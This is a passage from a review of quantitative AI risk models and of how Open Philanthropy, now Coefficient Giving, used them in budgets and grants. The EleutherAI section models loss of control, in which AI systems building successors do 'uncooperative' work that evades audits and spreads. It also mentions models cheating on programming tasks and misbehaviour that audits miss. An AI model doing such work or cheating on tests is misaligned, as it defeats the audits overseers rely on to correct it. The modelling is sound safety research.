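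Researchers can use both approaches and compare the answers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It also includes a small survey that asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about the total. When respondents were asked to suppose that AI had made the ability to build advanced attacks widely available, their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Estimates like these include whatever reactions the respondents thought of, but the survey doesn't show which ones. Checking models against records of real attacks would be a better test than agreement between two sets of opinions, but SaferAI has not yet done this with its models.

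SaferAI has begun applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Murray and colleagues also designed the method to cover loss of control over AI, but the team said on the forum that it was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

### EleutherAI's model of AI that builds AI

EleutherAI's model of loss of control tracks the work that AI systems do to build the next generation of AI. It divides this work into cooperative work, which makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee and correct. Each type tends to lead to more of the same. Work counts as uncooperative if sufficiently good later audits of the same system would flag it.

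The result depends mainly on three quantities. Leakage is the rate at which cooperative work produces uncooperative AI by accident. Relative reproduction is how well uncooperative work produces more of itself compared with cooperative work. EleutherAI's central estimate is that the two reproduce equally well. Coverage is the share of misbehaviour that people and cooperative AI have found and fixed.

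A simplified version of EleutherAI's equations shows how these fit together. If AI does all the work, both kinds reproduce equally well and every fix turns uncooperative work into cooperative work, then

new uncooperative share = (1 − coverage) × (leakage × cooperative share + uncooperative share)

Suppose the uncooperative share starts at 5%, as in EleutherAI's central case, with invented values of 10% for leakage and 25% for coverage. The next generation's share is 0.75 × (0.10 × 95% + 5%), or about 11%. The one after that is about 15%, and the share eventually settles at 23%. Halving leakage would lower that final share to 13%, while doubling coverage instead would lower it to 9%. In the full model, coverage also changes over time, improving with cooperative work on oversight and getting worse as automation creates more to check.

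With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a line it chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Any one of three changes would bring the share just below the line:

- half as much leakage;
- uncooperative work that reproduces about 30% less effectively than cooperative work;
- detection and repair that are three to six times as effective.

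With slightly more pessimistic estimates, uncooperative AI takes over completely in the model. EleutherAI concludes that the world is investing far too little in safety. The model includes no costs, so it can't be used to decide which of the three changes to pay for. Detection and repair might also be more effective than assumed without extra spending.

The 25% figure is not a reliable forecast, because EleutherAI built the model for situations in which cooperative work greatly outweighs uncooperative work, and considers it less informative above the 10% line. The model also leaves out the possibility that developers might respond to widespread misbehaviour by moving money from expansion to safety, which would improve the outcome, and that uncooperative systems might actively work against cooperative ones, which would worsen it.

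Like the AI Futures Model, EleutherAI's model is ambitious and has many uncertain parameters, but it measures time by how much AI labour has grown instead of predicting how fast AI will improve. In the central case, the share crosses 10% when AI contributes about ten times as much to AI development as people do. If growth continued at EleutherAI's central rate, that would be about 1.4 years after AI's contribution equalled people's.

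### What EleutherAI's measurements settle

EleutherAI uses the misbehaviour that AI companies measure today as a direct proxy for uncooperative work that reproduces itself. It acknowledges that not all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself. A system that cheats on a programming task, for example, may not affect how its successors behave. EleutherAI expects measured misbehaviour and self-reproducing uncooperative work to become more closely linked, and calls its treatment of this relationship crude. If only a fraction of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the share of work that is uncooperative stays small. But if some types of misbehaviour spread much better than others, they would come to dominate, and the risk could be greater than the model suggests.

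In reports that Anthropic publishes with its AI models, EleutherAI found support for one of the risk model's predictions, that newer audits would reveal more misbehaviour in the same AI system than older audits did. This means the older audits missed some misbehaviour, which matters for estimating coverage. It is weak support for the rest of the risk model, because better audits would find more misbehaviour whether or not misbehaviour reproduces itself. The risk model also makes a more distinctive prediction, which has not yet been tested, that misbehaviour will start to rise faster as AI takes over more of the development work from people.

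Audits measure only visible misbehaviour, so the modeller has to guess how much they miss. EleutherAI's central estimate is that about half of misbehaviour is visible today, so a true share of 5% would show up as 2.5%. If only a quarter were visible, the same 2.5% would mean a true share of 10%, which is at the high-risk threshold. EleutherAI says that its figures for current visibility, leakage and relative reproduction are based only on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments, and that better evidence could easily overturn them.

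It recommends that companies keep old AI systems, old audits and records of how people used the systems. Researchers could then run new audits on old systems to estimate how much the original audits missed. They could also run old audits on new systems to see whether misbehaviour is increasing or the tests are just getting better at finding it. The estimates would arrive late because they depend on audits that don't exist yet, and measuring how well misbehaviour reproduces itself would require separate studies.

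## How funders and policy groups used the models

Funders can use a model to set a budget, rank grants, find out which assumption people disagree about, or support a decision they have already made. The fullest public record of such uses comes from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith wrote his report there, and Davidson wrote his for the organization.

### A timelines report for a budget decision

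In 2016, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He based this estimate on conversations with technical advisers, and it became an important part of the case for senior staff to give AI risk extra attention. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Cotra said that by early 2019 Open Philanthropy was planning to expand its giving and had to decide which areas would get most of the extra money. AI would have a stronger claim if transformative AI was likely to arrive soon, so she set out to estimate the date more carefully.

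Cotra's report put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 12–15%, with a median date between 2050 and 2060. This agreed with Karnofsky's claim and so supported a decision Open Philanthropy had already made. The 2036 estimate was also lower than the 20–25% Cotra had expected and lower than several colleagues' best guesses, so someone who looked only at the number would have become slightly less worried.

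Cotra became more worried. A year of studying machine learning while building the model had convinced her that weaker systems would change the world a great deal before transformative AI arrived. She expected some of them to fail publicly, which would draw attention to safety and give Open Philanthropy more people to fund. The 12–15% figure does not reflect these expectations. It is unclear how much of the later budget depended on the report.

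Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes Cotra's and Davidson's reports, and an earlier version of the list from Open Philanthropy includes Carlsmith's. No known statement by the organisation's staff connects Carlsmith's or Davidson's report with a particular grant, hire or budget.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an outside critic recalls hearing from Open Philanthropy staff that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view. The critic also recalls hearing that this sort of view would govern the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's chances of a grant. If so, the reports influenced who got money and disadvantaged the institute, which expected AI to be far more dangerous. But this is one side's memory of a private conversation. The critic also remembers the leadership leaning towards later dates for advanced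 AI than Cotra's, while Cotra said that several colleagues gave early arrival a higher probability than she did. They could both be right if they had different people in mind.

### The value of the last dollar

Cotra also worked on a more direct link between a model and a budget. If each extra dollar does less good than the one before, the last dollar a funder gives away will do the least. Because a dollar spent today can't be spent at the end, the funder should pay for everything that does more good per dollar than that last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

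For its work on global poverty, Open Philanthropy could use GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, as a natural lower limit on how much good a dollar should do. The recipients are about 100 times poorer than the average American, so Cotra counts a dollar as doing roughly 100 times as much good for them. There are also so many of them that Open Philanthropy could have given away its whole fortune this way without the returns falling much.

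Cotra looked for something similar for existential risk. AI safety was a poor candidate because the field was small and most of the work was thinking, which is cheap. She chose biotechnology research, which is expensive, to speed up the response to new pathogens. Examples included vaccines against whole families of viruses and tools that identify a new virus on the spot. She thought a lot of money could cut the time from discovering a virus to distributing a vaccine or drug from as much as a year to a month or a few weeks.

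Her estimate assumed that society would develop these abilities eventually. The money would bring them forward by several months or a year and remove part of the risk of an existential pandemic in that time. The calculation is

cost per world saved = cost of the programme ÷ reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe

and the result was about $200 trillion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 billion programme brings the technology forward by one year, that the risk of an existential pandemic in that year is 0.01%, and that the technology would remove half of it. The reduction is 0.005 percentage points, and $10 billion ÷ 0.00005 is $200 trillion. Cotra thought this was quite good value, since it was less than two years of the world's output.

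A threshold of $200 trillion per world saved allows a funder to spend $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. A $10 million grant would meet it by reducing risk by 0.000005 percentage points, or one chance in 20 million. Most people who believe in an AI safety project at all would credit it with more than that. In Cook and Corlouer's model, an extra $400 million raises the chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points. That works out at $27 billion per world saved, and the threshold is more than 7,000 times higher. Their inputs were guesses too, but a threshold this easy to meet could hardly help anyone rank AI grants.

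Cotra meant the figure to be conservative, and expected the real last dollar to do better because Open Philanthropy would spread its money over several areas and she considered AI work more cost-effective at the time. The estimate was meant to test whether work on existential risk could make reasonable use of the entire fortune. If extra money would have achieved nothing, there would have been less reason to give that work a larger share. The estimate did not change near-term spending plans, because the organisation was already struggling to find enough projects focused on existential risk.

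Cotra (2021) said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held a week after the podcast came out, that she was still working out how much risk the last dollar would remove. In the new version, she focused on AI and imagined ten projects that would each take a tenth of the money.

Open Philanthropy's global health staff were meanwhile building a model of when to spend. Like Cook and Corlouer's, it weighed the growth of invested money against the loss from waiting. In the global health model, waiting was a loss because other donors would take the best opportunities or the problems would shrink on their own. The best policy under the model was to give away a constant share each year. Cotra's side of the organisation did not build such a model. She expected the best opportunities in AI safety to come five or ten years before transformative AI, when funders would know more about the danger than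 they did at the time, but less money would have arrived than would later.

The donors strongly influenced the overall pace of spending. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures provides most of the money, want to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending this requires.

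### Dividing money between worldviews

Whether $200 trillion per world saved is a good price depends on whom the funder counts, which a better estimate of pandemic risk would not settle. Divided among the 8 billion people now alive, it is $25,000 a life. That is far less than the $10 million Jones used for an American life, but probably several times what a good malaria charity spends to save a life. If the funder also counts the people who would live in the future, and they make the total a thousand times larger, the price falls to $25 a life, far below the malaria charity's.

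Open Philanthropy dealt with such questions by dividing its money between worldviews. *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization* quotes its definition of a worldview as a highly debatable "set of beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving". Cotra described three main ones. The longtermist worldview prioritizes the distant future and therefore existential risk, while the other two focus on helping people or animals in the nearer term.

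A donor who ranked grants by expected value would give everything to longtermism. Suppose the donor thinks longtermism has a 1% chance of being right, but that if it is, a dollar given to a longtermist grant does a million times as much good as one given to the alternative. The expected value of the longtermist grant is then 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, compared with less than 1 for the alternative. Cotra said that longtermists think the future could be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, so making the donor more sceptical would hardly change the result.

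Karnofsky (2016) had explained in *Worldview Diversification* that many of the comparisons the organisation wanted to make depended on very debatable questions, such as whether chickens have essentially no moral significance or matter at least 1–10% as much as humans. In the forum version, he wrote that the organisation aimed to be risk neutral, because a funder that fails to do any good suffers nothing like a bankruptcy. The split was therefore not a way to avoid risk, and the organisation differed from Duffy's cautious donors, who would avoid long shots even within a single worldview.

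Cotra had once been more willing to rely entirely on the longtermist argument, but she became less comfortable with it as she followed the reasoning further. A huge future civilisation might run computer simulations of its own past. If it spent 0.1% of its resources on them, most people who seem to be living at the start of the space age would be inside a simulation, and the future would be worth at most 1,000 times as much as the present. One speculative argument would then remove most of the enormous value that another had added to the future. Cotra did not resolve this problem. She compared the reasoning to a "train going to crazy town" and said she now had more sympathy for colleagues who got off a stop before she did.

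One of Cotra's alternatives was a "fairness agreement". It treats each worldview as a person who receives a third of the money before knowing anything about the world. If these people then discovered that there were no animals, the one who cares most about animals should hand over their share, because they would have agreed to do so in advance. Likewise, the longtermist should give up money if existential risk turns out to be tiny and receive more if it turns out to be high. But nobody knows what these imaginary people would have expected beforehand. Cotra suggested using such agreements for perhaps a quarter of the money. For the rest, she favoured a mixture of dividing it by how plausible each worldview seems and giving it to the one with the most at stake.

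Open Philanthropy also had a practical reason for the split. It wanted to show that careful, quantitative philanthropy could work. Work on existential risk offers little feedback, so the donors might never find out whether their grants helped. Putting all the money there could have made the approach look like a failure.

The share for AI safety therefore depended partly on a compromise that none of the risk models includes. Within the longtermist share, diminishing returns mattered more. Cotra thought AI was probably a bigger problem than engineered pandemics, but that the last dollar spent on AI would do less good than the best remaining biosecurity grant, so the organisation funded both.

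### Looking for the assumption that matters

In 2023, Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to challenge its estimates. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays that would influence the funder's views on the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of a catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries and a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run a tournament on existential risk.

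In a comment on the results, Schukraft wrote that he would not interpret the winning entries as moving the judges' views "a ton". The judges had picked the best challenges to their own position, so most winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. The contest helped Open Philanthropy understand the objections better, but there is little sign that it changed the organisation's estimates or grants.

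In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra identified a different assumption, how much AGI would speed up economic growth, as a main source of disagreement. Some informed people expect AGI to add 0.3 percentage points a year, while others expect growth of more than 1,000% a year. The host, Rob Wiblin, thought that almost anyone who switched from one view to the other would also change what they worked on.

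The disagreement also affects policy. Cotra said that people who want to speed AI up often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would prefer 35. People who fear a catastrophe may expect society to be overturned within a few years, or even weeks, and would prefer 10 years. Wiblin observed that the two camps might want a similar pace but support opposite policies because their forecasts differ. A model of takeoff speed is useful here even if nobody trusts its exact dates, because it can show which inputs produce the slow forecast and which produce the fast one.

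Theoretical arguments have not resolved the disagreement. One side thinks people always underestimate bottlenecks, and the other thinks people always invoke them without checking how much they would slow progress. Cotra preferred to measure how much AI already speeds up software and AI research. METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down, but a later METR study, which the AI Futures Project used, found a small speed-up.

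Touzet et al. and GATE's developers proposed ways for governments to use their work, but these proposals don't show that any government has done so.

### Choosing grants by judgment

In the 2021 interview, Cotra said that Open Philanthropy's global health staff used quantitative estimates "way, way more" than its longtermist staff. The global health side could compare hundreds of possible causes by how much they improved lives per dollar, and Open Philanthropy published how cost-effective a global health grant had to be. The longtermist side had picked problems with perhaps ten people working on them. It spent most of its effort persuading others that these problems were worth working on, so it seldom had a list of options to rank.

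Its public explanations of AI grants have also relied on other kinds of argument. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* begins with a precedent from 1991, when two foundations funded a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, whose report was influential. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* argues that philanthropy should fund work on worst-case risks because companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to do so. Neither argument depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, although someone who thought catastrophe extremely unlikely would presumably reject both.

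By late 2025 grantmakers had more options to choose from, but part of their work was still to create them. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025) wrote that he spent most of his time getting better proposals rather than judging the ones he had. A researcher once asked him for $10,000 to run an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million to try something more ambitious, and they founded a company that works on proving software correct. A cost-effectiveness model would have scored only the $10,000 request, because the larger project had not yet been proposed. Mendel also called his team's strategy "underdeveloped", though the team's grants had grown from $40 million to over $140 million in a year.

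Spending then rose much faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The head of this work gives shorter AI timelines as a major reason. They attribute the change in their own forecast to rapid technical progress, AI that can write software by itself, AI companies' revenue and everyday use of AI, and add that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. The post names no quantitative models, though they may have influenced some of those experts.

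The rise matches the direction Cook and Corlouer recommended, though the post does not use a calculation like theirs. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It also expects new donors to enter the field and wants enough strong organisations to exist by then. It thinks most of its current work would be worthwhile even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive, so its choice of grants depends less on any forecast.

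The organisation has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Cotra's timelines report took about two years. She wrote it for sceptical academics, but by the time she published a draft, GPT-3 had persuaded some of them to expect AGI sooner than she did. She wondered at the time whether making such detailed forecasts was a sustainable way to work.

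Staff time is now the main limit on Coefficient Giving's grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 hiring post, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that much of this money would otherwise go unspent for another year. A funder with plenty of money but too little staff time should rank grants by the risk they remove per hour of work rather than per dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million grant removes one unit of risk, a $5 million grant removes three, and each takes two weeks to investigate. The smaller grant removes more risk per dollar, but the larger one removes three times as much for the same work. Most cost-effectiveness models in use divide by dollars, so a funder short of staff time could choose the wrong grant by following one.

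One commenter on the hiring post doubted that grantmaking had to be so slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, recruits temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two looking into organisations and then give millions of dollars to those that seem good and short of money. The commenter, who had sometimes been one of these grantmakers, named five organisations that could probably each make good use of another $10 million. The commenter argued that this approach either works, in which case Coefficient Giving could copy it, or does harm, in which case the fund should stop. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some organisations could use more money well, but not well enough to clear its "ROI bar", the minimum return it accepts on a grant. Others were waiting for an investigation or wanted money from a different funder. Coefficient Giving therefore still uses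 the idea behind the last-dollar estimate, though the reply does not include a figure for the bar.

Relying on judgment also makes it more important who the grantmakers are. A commenter on Mendel's post thought most of the organisation's grantmakers did not understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to recognise work that might solve them. Another, commenting on the hiring post, said the organisation's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and wanted a public account of what had gone wrong. Such an account is easier to write if someone recorded, when the grant was made, what they expected it to achieve and how likely they thought that was.

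Cotra makes a modest case for modelling. The most important number in her report, the computing power needed to train transformative AI, was also the hardest to defend, and she caught herself writing pages of respectable machine-learning theory to make up for it. She decided that her job was to set out the arguments and show how the inputs lead to the result, so that the next person could change the numbers without repeating the work. GiveWell goes further by publishing a spreadsheet with a column for each researcher's answers, and it usually reports the median. Cotra said Open Philanthropy would have liked to do more of this, but it often had only one person who knew a subject deeply.

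Coefficient Giving still pays for modelling by others. Its grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which built GATE and the playground for Davidson's model. That is more than double the funder's support for Epoch over the previous four years. Epoch plans to use the money to roughly triple its capacity, partly through new programmes on the economics of AI.
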